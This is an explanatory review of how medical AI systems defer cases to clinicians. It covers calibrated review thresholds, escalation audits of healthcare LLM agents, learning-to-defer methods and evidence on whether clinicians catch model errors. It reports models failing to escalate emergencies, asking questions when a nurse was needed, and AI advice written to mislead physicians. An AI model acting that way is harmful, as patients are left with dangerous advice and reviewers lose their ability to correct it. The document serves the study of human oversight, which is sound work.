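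*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, June 2026), a system for checking summaries of medical records, sets separate targets for hallucinations and omissions. A language model scores every sentence, and the system marks summary sentences that the record may not support and record sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. At most 15% of summaries should contain an unmarked hallucination, and on average at most 15% of a record's omissions should go unmarked.

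The system met both targets on all five kinds of document, but the review load differed greatly. It marked 8% to 24% of the sentences in a summary to control hallucinations, and 26% to 72% of the sentences in the source to control omissions. One hospital's discharge records averaged 359 sentences, and a doctor would have had to read 236 of those sentences, which saves little over reading the whole record.

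Part of that load comes from how Bedi and colleagues defined an omission. GPT-5 supplied the labels and counted 61% of the sentences in those records as important and missing from the summaries. The summaries were only about a tenth as long as the records, so they could never have included all of these sentences. A stricter definition of "important" would reduce the load, but someone would have to decide what a doctor can safely not know, and doctors disagree about this. When two clinicians labelled notes from the same consultations, 7% of omissions went unmarked when judged by one clinician's labels and 21% when judged by the other's.

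In a small trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software pointed out rose from 50% to 79%, and reviews took no longer. Much of the gain came from the software's marks, as the share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50% to 60%, which could be chance.

Bedi and colleagues also tested adding a filter after calibration. They calibrated a rule that marked important sentences, then hid those that the summary already seemed to cover. The share of omissions left unmarked rose to between 19% and 50%, above the 15% target. A clinic could make the same mistake by calibrating a threshold and later adding an exception for, say, patients under 40 to reduce the nurses' workload.

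### Letting the model decide

There is poor evidence that a clinic could skip the threshold and just tell the model to hand over any case it is unsure about. *When silence is safer*, a 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, found that leading models still struggle to refuse inappropriate requests, and that few benchmarks test abstention in realistic medical situations. Most of the methods it covers use something outside the model to decide when the model should abstain.

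The review separates abstaining because uncertainty is high from declining because an answer could cause harm. An uncertainty threshold helps only with the first. A model may give the correct number of pills in a lethal dose with high confidence, so the threshold would not withhold the answer from a person at risk of suicide. A service needs a separate rule for such cases, and the rule should bring in a person, since a bare refusal leaves the patient alone with the problem.

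How often models abstain also depends on how the option is worded. In *CLEAR* (2026), models abstained most often when the option was an outright rejection, less often when it was an admission of not knowing, and least often, below the rate expected by chance, when it meant seeking help from others. The pattern held for GPT-4o and most of the open models, which are all fairly old, and larger models in one family were no more consistent. Deferral to a nurse is a request for help, so a clinic that lets the model decide when to defer would be relying on the form of abstention that these models chose least often.

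Li and colleagues compared calibrated cut-offs with letting MedRAX, an agent that uses a language model to read chest X-rays, choose which predictions to accept on a second collection of images. On its own, MedRAX accepted 66% of predictions, and accepted errors made up 20.9% of all cases. With the cut-offs, it accepted 68% and accepted errors fell to 4.6% of cases, although three of the 12 findings still missed the 5% target. About 32% of predictions needed review, against 8.7% on the first collection, so a hospital shouldn't assume its review load will match another's.

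### Asking the patient

The software can sometimes resolve a doubtful message by asking the patient a question instead of sending it to a nurse. In the earlier example, 975 people wrote about a headache without saying how fast it came on. Five had a bleed, 20 had a sudden headache with a harmless cause, and the rest had pain that came on gradually.

- If the software reassures everyone, it misses five bleeds, which costs 5,000 units.
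- If a nurse reviews every message at 1 unit each and catches 90% of the bleeds, the total is about 1,475.
- If the software asks everyone about onset, at a tenth of a unit per question, and sends those with a sudden onset to hospital, the total is about 118.

The last figure holds only if everyone replies accurately. If a tenth never replied and the clinic did nothing about it, the missed bleeds would add about 500 units on average. A nurse should therefore ring anyone who hasn't answered within a set time. The software also shouldn't ask a question when the message already describes an emergency, because the patient would lose time waiting on an answer that wouldn't change the advice.

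Models make this mistake often, according to an October audit by Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*. The researchers wrote 40 scenarios, such as calls to a nurse line and requests for repeat prescriptions, and turned them into 400 test episodes. In some episodes, a key fact was missing, out of date or contradicted, or a warning sign appeared only after the request. The model had to answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate to a person.

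Of five small open-weight models tested, the largest chose an acceptable action in 97% of the straightforward episodes but failed to escalate 32% of the cases that required it, usually responding with a question instead. Llama-3.2-3B responded with a question in 70% of the cases it should have escalated. In one episode, a patient who wanted more thyroid medicine also reported palpitations, tremor and weight loss. One model's response identified these as signs of too much thyroid hormone but still requested clarification.

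Telling the models to look out for missing information and warning signs helped some but made one worse, because that model began asking questions in cases it had previously escalated. Tuning a threshold on stated confidence alone didn't help, since the best setting changed none of the models' actions.

They then built a controller that chooses among the actions with two thresholds. It computes a risk score:

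R = w₁ × (1 − confidence) + w₂ × conflict + w₃ × missing + w₄ × danger

The last three signals, which indicate contradictory information, missing information and dangerous symptoms, are each 1 if the text contains certain words or phrases and 0 otherwise. If R reaches the upper threshold, the controller escalates the case. If R lies between the two thresholds and the model had chosen to answer, the controller makes the model ask a question instead. Otherwise the model's choice stands.

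Suppose every weight is 0.5 and the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.8. If the model is 90% confident but the message lacks a key fact, the score is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, which is between the thresholds, so the software asks a question. If the message also mentions crushing chest pain, the score rises to 1.05, which is above the upper threshold, so a nurse takes over.

With weights and thresholds chosen on a separate set of 80 episodes, the controller reduced missed escalations from 32–97% to 12–24%, but it also escalated 7–17% of the cases that didn't need it. Confidence contributed almost nothing, since the controller did equally well without it for four models and better without it for the largest. Rules about message content may therefore be more useful than another uncertainty score, at least with models this small.

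The controller's rules depended heavily on exact wording, however. Zheng and colleagues reworded 30 trigger phrases, for example replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea". The rules caught every original phrase and none of the reworded ones. They also raised a false alarm about a numb arm because the words "pharmacy, lot number" contain "numb". A language model could presumably recognise symptoms in any wording, but a simpler program the researchers tried, which compares meanings, caught only 30% of the reworded phrases about missing information.

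The audit also gave missed escalations much less weight than the triage examples here, counting each as five times as bad as a needless one. When the researchers raised the ratio to 20, every model's net score was negative, even with the controller. The figures are a poor guide to current products because one author decided all the correct actions without a clinician, and stronger models might do far better.

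## Choosing between the model and the clinician case by case

A threshold on the model's uncertainty sends a case to a nurse whether or not she would do better. Often she would, but some cases are hard for everyone, and a few are harder for people than for software. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is bad at recognising the kind without pigment. An ordinary threshold would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, patients are better off with the program's uncertain answer. The paper's alternative, learning to defer, uses past cases to estimate whether the program or the doctor is more likely to be right about the next one.

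### Comparing two error rates

The loss for a single case, in the form that Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) use in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* but with a cost added for the review, is:

loss = (1 − d) × [model wrong] + d × ([clinician wrong] + c)

Here d is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers, each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not, and c is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. The average loss is lowest when the system defers exactly those cases where

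chance the model is wrong > chance the clinician is wrong + c

Suppose the model is wrong about 8% of a certain kind of message and nurses are wrong about 12%. If a clinic sends nurses every message that the model has more than a 5% chance of getting wrong, nurses will review all of these. For every 1,000 messages, errors rise from 80 to 120, and the clinic pays for 1,000 reviews. The nurses could still correct 60 of the model's 80 errors, a catch rate of 75%, while getting wrong 100 messages that the model would have got right. A threshold based only on the catch rate leaves out those 100 errors. Something similar happened in Spek and colleagues' study of breathless callers, where changes by Dutch nurses and GPs left slightly fewer of the dangerous cases at a top urgency level than the software had proposed.

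The same threshold can also defer too few cases. If the model is wrong about 3% of repeat-prescription requests and nurses about 0.5%, the model still answers them all, although deferring them to nurses would prevent about 25 errors per 1,000 requests. Deferring them is worthwhile if preventing one error matters more than avoiding 40 reviews.

Weighting errors by harm can change the decision for the messages where the model is wrong 8% of the time. Suppose that, in 1,000 such messages, 8 of the model's 80 errors are missed emergencies, but only 2 of the nurses' 120 are. If a missed emergency counts as 1,000 units and any other error or a review counts as 1, the total is 8,072 for the model and 3,118 for the nurses, including their 1,000 reviews. The clinic should then defer these messages to the nurses.

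Madras and colleagues prove that a threshold based on a fixed penalty for deferring is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who never erred. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives a more general condition for pairs of models. The first model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer if it ranks cases in the same order as that model's advantage over the second. This condition fails when the second decision-maker is a specialist who is good at only some cases, or when both are guessing on the hardest ones.

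### What the system has to learn from

In the one-stage form, developers train the model and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more possible answer, so a triage model with four urgency levels would have five. For each training case, the loss is:

−log(probability of the right level) − [clinician right] × log(probability of "defer")

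The five probabilities add up to 1, so "defer" gains probability only from cases that the clinician got right. With enough data, "defer" has the highest probability exactly when the clinician is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. A model trained this way can also focus on the cases that clinicians handle badly, which helps if the model is small or has little training data.

A clinic that rents a commercial language model usually can't retrain it this way. In the two-stage form, developers leave the model unchanged and train a separate, usually much smaller program, called a router, to choose whether the model or the clinician decides each case.

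Both forms need cases with a clinician's decision and the true answer, and a router also needs the model's answer or score. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) points out that collecting both human decisions and true labels is expensive. A clinic with an archive of patients' messages already has its nurses' decisions and can run the model over the old messages in an afternoon, but it usually lacks a record of what turned out to be wrong with the patients. Showing that nurses err on 12% of one kind of message and the model on 8% would take roughly 800 messages of that kind, each with the nurse's decision, the model's answer and the true answer.

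Once the model starts answering messages, nurses no longer record decisions on the ones it handles. The clinic would have to keep sending nurses a random sample of those messages, without the model's answers, to find out whether the comparison between the model and the nurses still holds.

Researchers have often avoided the expense of using real clinicians by simulating them. Madras and colleagues used partly simulated decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in their chest X-ray test. Such tests can show that a method finds differences between people and models, but not that real clinicians differ from a model in a way the method could use.

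### Breast cancer and tuberculosis screening

The best-known test with real clinicians' decisions is of CoDoC, a two-stage system from Google that *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes a router that uses only the diagnostic AI's confidence score. The router estimates from past cases how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, smooths the estimates, and defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better.

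In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram and may call in a third. Dvijotham and colleagues used the records of 25,856 women to simulate CoDoC deferring cases to this process. CoDoC found as many cancers, reduced the number of women called back for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and cut readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. It deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI did worse than the readers, although it did not have their ages. With plenty of past cases, searching for the best pair of cut-offs worked about as well as CoDoC's smoothing. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including the clinicians' decisions when setting the cut-offs.

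The tuberculosis results show more about when deferral fails. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial systems on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, and all five outperformed the radiologists. Deferral still reduced false alarms for three of them, because a less accurate reader can help if it makes different mistakes. For the two strongest systems, deferral gave no benefit. The researchers then trained the router on the test answers and let it defer on up to ten separate ranges of scores. It hardly improved on the AI alone, even with that unfair advantage. A clinic with records of its patients' true outcomes could run the same check before paying for reviewers.

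### Deferring with or without the model's advice

A system that defers a case can also decide whether the clinician sees the model's answer. An Oxford team added this option in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, September 2026). They used 324 chest X-rays that several radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. For each of 14 possible findings, a router chose between the AI, an unaided radiologist and a radiologist who could see the AI's output. The table gives the share of findings judged correctly, with results from two larger collections below.

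| X-ray collection | AI alone | Human alone | Human always assisted | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with optional guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR (real readers, with and without AI) | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| VinDr-CXR (AI and assisted reader simulated) | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| CheXpert (AI and assisted reader simulated) | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |

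On the real readings, always showing the AI's output barely helped, because it improved the radiologists' accuracy on some findings and not on others. Choosing when to show it cut errors by about two thirds, but this probably overstates what a hospital would gain. The study pooled the radiologists into a single average reader, so it didn't test how well the router would suit any one of them. Ordinary deferral did no better than the AI alone, and Sun and colleagues suspect it overfit a small dataset. If so, part of the gap between the last two columns is due to poor training of the deferral system rather than to guidance.

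The saving in labour is also doubtful. The system deferred 38% of its decisions, but a fixed list that assigned each finding to the model or a radiologist, whatever the X-ray showed, was just as accurate. Since 38% of the 14 findings is about five, a radiologist might have to open every X-ray to check the same five findings.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, cite an experiment in which people did better when they were told that the AI had deferred a case but were not shown its prediction. They argue that a system should therefore decide jointly whether to defer and what to show. Clinicians who see a model's answer may follow it even when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had answered correctly on their own kept their answer only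 65% of the time when a language model gave them wrong advice.

### What exists for language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies of medical images, where a program chooses among a few labels and a later test can show whether the program or the clinician was right. Most work on language models has not compared the model with the clinician.

*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) describes a guided deferral system that classifies written reports of spinal scans by whether they describe narrowing of the spine at a given level. The language model gives its best reason for and against narrowing, then a probability. A probe on the model's activations gives a second estimate. The system defers the cases with the least certain estimates to a clinician, along with the model's reasoning.

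In a pilot, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds judged the 30 most uncertain cases. They answered first and saw the model's reasoning only if their answer differed from the model's. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were more likely to change their answers when the model was right than when it was wrong. This is encouraging evidence for sending an explanation with a deferred case. But none of the participants specialised in spinal disorders, and a specialist would have less to learn from the model. The system also defers cases based only on the model's uncertainty, so it could still send a case to someone less accurate than the model.

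*L2D-Clinical* (2026) learns when to defer on clinical text, but it defers to GPT-5 rather than to a person. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) tested deferral on hospital discharge summaries and X-rays. Its results suggest that the model's uncertainty is still worth including when comparing the model with the clinician. In one X-ray task, adding an uncertainty estimate to the deferral algorithm cut the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36% with no loss of performance.

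The better choice between model and clinician may also change during a conversation. *DoC* (2026) tested a model that follows emergency dialogues and can either name a diagnosis or wait for more information. After 30% of the dialogue, the model was right in 70% of 60 cases and a clinician trained in emergency medical work in 62%. After the whole dialogue, the clinician was right in 90% and the model in 80%. These gaps amount to only five or six cases, and the study tested only one clinician. But if the pattern holds, a service that compares nurses and models on complete records will make the wrong choice for patients who have typed only one sentence so far.

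### The cases that reach the reviewer

When software handles the easy cases, clinicians are left with a harder mix than the one their accuracy was measured on. Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) measured how much harder in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, using 414 chest X-rays and an AI that looks for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition.

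| X-rays | Physicians right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.8% | 84.7% |
| The 20.8% where the AI was unsure | 69.8% | 59.6% |
| The 5.6% where the physician was unsure | 62.6% | 79.4% |

Deferring the AI's doubtful X-rays to physicians made sense here, since the physicians were ten percentage points more accurate on them, and the combination was right 86.9% of the time. But a hospital that assumed its physicians would match their 80.8% average on the deferred X-rays would have expected about 89%, and its physicians would have misread nearly a third of those X-rays. Deferral worked because the physicians and the AI were seldom unsure about the same X-ray. In triage, the nurse and the AI are more likely to be unsure about the same case when the difficulty comes from something the patient left out, unless the nurse asks about it.

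Harder cases presumably take longer. Suppose triage takes a nurse six minutes per message on average, but the doubtful 30% of messages take ten. Leaving the rest to software removes 70% of her messages but only half her work. She also loses the straightforward cases that gave her a break between difficult ones. The physicians in Farzaneh and colleagues' study read the full mix, so their results don't show how a whole shift of ambiguous cases would affect them.

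People's accuracy varies even when the cases are similar. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether a clinician's recent decisions were right and defers to the clinician less when accuracy drops. In tests with simulated experts, it did better than ordinary learning to defer. Triage services find out too slowly whether decisions were right to use this method, so they would have to rely on cruder information, such as how long a nurse has been on shift.

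### Limited staff

A clinic with few nurses has to choose which messages would benefit most from their review. Suppose the nurses have time for 100 messages, and two groups of 100 are waiting. In the first group, the model would get 30 wrong and the nurses 28. In the second, the model would get 12 wrong and the nurses 2. Ranking by the model's uncertainty would send the nurses the first group and prevent two errors, while ranking by how much the nurses would reduce errors would send them the second and prevent ten.

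*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the best rule under limited capacity gives each decision-maker a "shadow price", which rises as their time gets scarcer, and sends each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that amount. With one model and one group of nurses, this means giving the nurses the cases where their advantage is largest until their time runs out. When staff differ in skill, the hard cases all tend to go to the most expert person. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026), a system for glaucoma screening, adds a penalty during training to prevent this and takes into account which readers are available.

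Giving experts a fixed share of the work doesn't account for a sudden rush. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a system in which questions deferred by a language model wait in a queue for experts. Their rule for deferring considers both the expert's time and the delay. If the expert's time counts as a quarter of an error and nobody is waiting, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. If the delay from the queue counts as another fifth of an error, the cut-off falls to 55%.

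The logic is sound, but in a clinic it means the software's decisions are riskiest on the busiest nights. A shortage of nurses would raise the rate of automation, which a manager could easily mistake for progress.

Saketos and colleagues also address the lack of feedback on answers that no expert reviews. If the first few reviews at some confidence level happen to find correct answers, the software may stop sending answers at that level to an expert, and many wrong answers could then go undetected. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy until enough reviews have come in. This caution was necessary because on medical exam questions the confidence score, the share of 20 answers that agreed, was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers from a small Qwen model agreed, they were right only 79% of the time.

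However, the experts in this model are always right, an assumption that learning to defer was meant to remove. The queue can also fill up, after which the software must answer every new question, even doubtful ones. A triage service would need a separate route for possible emergencies.

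## How well people catch a model's errors

Review is only worth its cost if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. The cost example above assumed that nurses catch 90% of the missed emergencies they review. In experiments, clinicians shown wrong advice by software often do much worse than that. In real clinics, they also ignore a good deal of correct advice.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A mistake of either kind would leave the woman with the headache at home with a bleed. If the model tells her to book a routine appointment and a nurse approves the reply, the nurse has accepted wrong advice. If the model sends her to hospital and the nurse cancels the trip because the headache sounds ordinary, the nurse has rejected right advice.

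Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation when the available evidence should have led the person to reject it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* notes that the bias can also lead people not to act because the software didn't prompt them. A nurse who would normally ask how fast a headache came on may not think of the question when reading a finished reply that doesn't include it.

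The idea that trust should match a system's real ability comes from a 2004 model by Lee and See in automation research. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) applies it to language models. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less than its abilities justify.

To catch errors, a reviewer has to tell good replies from bad ones as well as trust the model the right amount. A nurse who knows that a model is right 99% of the time has calibrated trust, but if she therefore approves every reply, she approves every error too. An uncertainty signal likewise needs discrimination as well as calibration.

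### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors but also wrongly overturns 1% of the correct replies. That leaves 40 of the original 100 errors and adds 99 new ones, for a total of 139, so review has raised the error rate from 1% to 1.39%.

The table shows what the same reviewer would do with better and worse models.

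| Wrong before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Correct replies wrongly overturned | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 400 | 90 | 490 (4.9%) |
| 100 (1%) | 40 | 99 | 139 (1.39%) |
| 10 (0.1%) | 4 | 100 | 104 (1.04%) |

If the reviewer catches a share q of the errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct replies, review reduces the number of errors only when the model's error rate is above f ÷ (q + f). Here q is 0.60 and f is 0.01, so the threshold is about 1.6%. As models improve, reviewers therefore have to become much better at leaving correct replies alone, or review will add more errors than it removes.

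Weighting errors by harm changes the result. Suppose 10 of the 100 wrong replies are missed emergencies that cause 1,000 units of harm each, while every other error causes 1 unit. If the reviewer's own mistakes only cause needless visits, review cuts total harm from 10,090 units to 4,135, even though it increases the number of errors.

But a reviewer can also wrongly reassure a patient whom the model had correctly sent to hospital. Six such mistakes among the 99 would cancel the whole benefit. If there are 200 emergencies and the model gets 190 of them right, a reviewer who overturns 1% of those 190 will make about two such mistakes. Review is still worthwhile in that case if each review takes less than about 0.4 units of staff time.

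### Three studies in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence on how clinicians use a language model's advice comes from Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to comment on the officers' notes. The officers make every decision themselves, so Penda has not delegated anything to the model.

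In the first version, officers clicked a button to ask for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, and 50 responses contained a hallucination. But 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable medicine or the omission of an important possible diagnosis. Officers adopted this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, a total of 58%. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

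Sivanathan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that clinicians do not reliably catch a model's failures. The study also found that officers acted on only 22% of the helpful advice, which makes the result look even worse, because they seem to have preferred bad advice to good.

A less alarming explanation may be that officers could often "adopt" harmful advice by leaving their plan unchanged, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing it. When the researchers audited the harmful recommendations rated as major, they found that most were omissions, in which the model had failed to catch an officer's error or had endorsed a wrong test or treatment the officer had already written down. Many of the major ratings were also judgement calls, and one reviewer supplied 10 of the 37. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients would have done better without the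 tool.

The second version checks every consultation automatically. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and, for serious ones, a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without access to the tool. Penda had assigned access at random. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a sample of the notes. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, the step at which someone should have asked about the onset of the headache.

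Officers hardly responded to the tool at first. Early on, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. Treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month, which could be chance, compared with 13% afterwards. The coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but Penda was rewarding officers for agreeing with the model, which would also push them to agree when it was wrong.

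Korom and colleagues' results have other weaknesses. The raters saw only the notes, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes may improve the notes more than the care. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

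Penda also had to make missing history less likely to trigger a red alert, because red alerts appeared too often for officers to act on them all. A service that wants software to warn about unasked questions will face the same problem, since nearly every short consultation leaves something out.

The randomised trial that followed was less encouraging. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), 103 officers treated 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool but was compatible with no effect. Individual patients may still have benefited. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would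 have missed "on any other day".

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of those decisions unjustified. Because so little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to follow good advice fully. Undertrust was therefore a much bigger problem than overtrust among red alerts. The sample included only red alerts, so it could not show how often officers relied on a green tick beside a mistake.

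### Experiments with wrong advice

To measure how many errors clinicians catch, researchers need to know which advice is wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious planted errors. The group given errors scored 76%, compared with 90% for the other group, according to Ashoo (2026) in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*.

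About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than 14 points. But the comparison group had good advice, which may have raised its score, so the 14-point gap does not show how far the errors lowered physicians' scores below their unaided level. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Ashoo reports that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can show only that the course was not enough to prevent the bias.

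In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a study in which researchers gave 225 physicians written cases about critically ill neurological patients, along with AI advice. The physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the advice steered them towards one, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 noticed that the advice had been manipulated. Advice written to mislead is presumably more persuasive than an accidental error, so these results are closer to a worst case than to what would happen in an ordinary clinic.

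Experience only partly protects clinicians from a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists.

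Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support made them less accurate than they were with no support. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it. Beginners may be the least able to benefit from explanations when they are correct and the most likely to believe them when they are wrong.

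People also seem to be bad at finding errors in a model's text. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher. At that detection rate, a reviewer would miss 84 of the 100 wrong replies in the example above. More experienced clinicians might do better. In Bedi and colleagues' small trial, clinicians checking summaries for omissions found half of them without help from the software.

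None of these figures is a good estimate of how many errors a nurse would catch in a working clinic. A nurse might catch more, because someone reading a written case can't phone the patient. But the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment received wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, a higher rate than any clinic would knowingly accept, and errors that frequent gave them more reason to stay alert than a nurse would have.

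### Why reviewers miss errors

Suppose a nurse reviews 40 replies an evening. If 1% are wrong, she will see an error every two or three evenings. If 0.1% miss an emergency, she will see one of those about every 25 evenings. On the other 24, skimming would miss no more emergencies than careful reading and she would go home earlier, so she may reasonably conclude that skimming is safe. A more accurate model makes this problem worse because she has even fewer chances to learn that skimming is unsafe.

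The errors are also hard to see. Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which people put more trust in fluent, well-structured text, whether or not it was accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that language models increase automation bias for this reason, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. In Ryser and colleagues' survey of 192 people, about one in ten said they adjusted their trust to the situation, for example when making an important decision. The junior clinicians' results suggest that being more careful when the stakes are high may not help people find more errors, perhaps because they still have to know enough to recognise one.

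Thorough checking takes time that reviewers often lack. Ashoo divides it into three steps:

1. Check that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them.
2. Check that the model has interpreted them correctly, including their limitations.
3. Check that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient.

The first step is quick, but the third may require the physician to work out the answer independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check. If so, physicians are least likely to carefully review the replies that most need it.

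Skills may also fade when clinicians stop practising them. Agweyu and colleagues warn of this in their trial report, citing an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it to detect them, and in 22% of those done without it afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall, but the result is worrying for any plan that depends on people catching what software misses.

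The study of Kenyan clinics by Korom and colleagues provides some evidence in the other direction. Among officers who could see AI Consult's alerts, the share of visits in which its first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. The officers who saw the alerts apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out. They did the work themselves before AI Consult commented on it. A nurse who only approves finished replies doesn't get that practice, so it might help to have her triage some messages without the model.

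### Showing confidence

If clinicians could see which advice was doubtful, they could focus on checking it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this idea. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families and shown with a traffic light. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

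This is the most direct evidence that displaying uncertainty can help, and it comes from a fairly recent model. The trial tested both cues together, so it's unclear which one mattered. Planted errors probably also suit the method, because other models will often detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into one model's advice. If several models make the same mistake independently, the light may well be green despite the error.

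A green signal can also give false reassurance. In Korom and colleagues' study, physician raters found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of the visits where AI Consult's final signal on the diagnosis was red, and in 20.5% of those where it was green. The signal was clearly informative, but a clinician who stopped checking whenever it was green would have missed many errors, even allowing for how often the raters disagreed.

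### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, so that its answer can't shape their first impression. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse among 70 American physicians using a customised version of GPT-4. After the physician and the model had both assessed a case, the model summarised where they agreed and disagreed.

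| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Physician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the physician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

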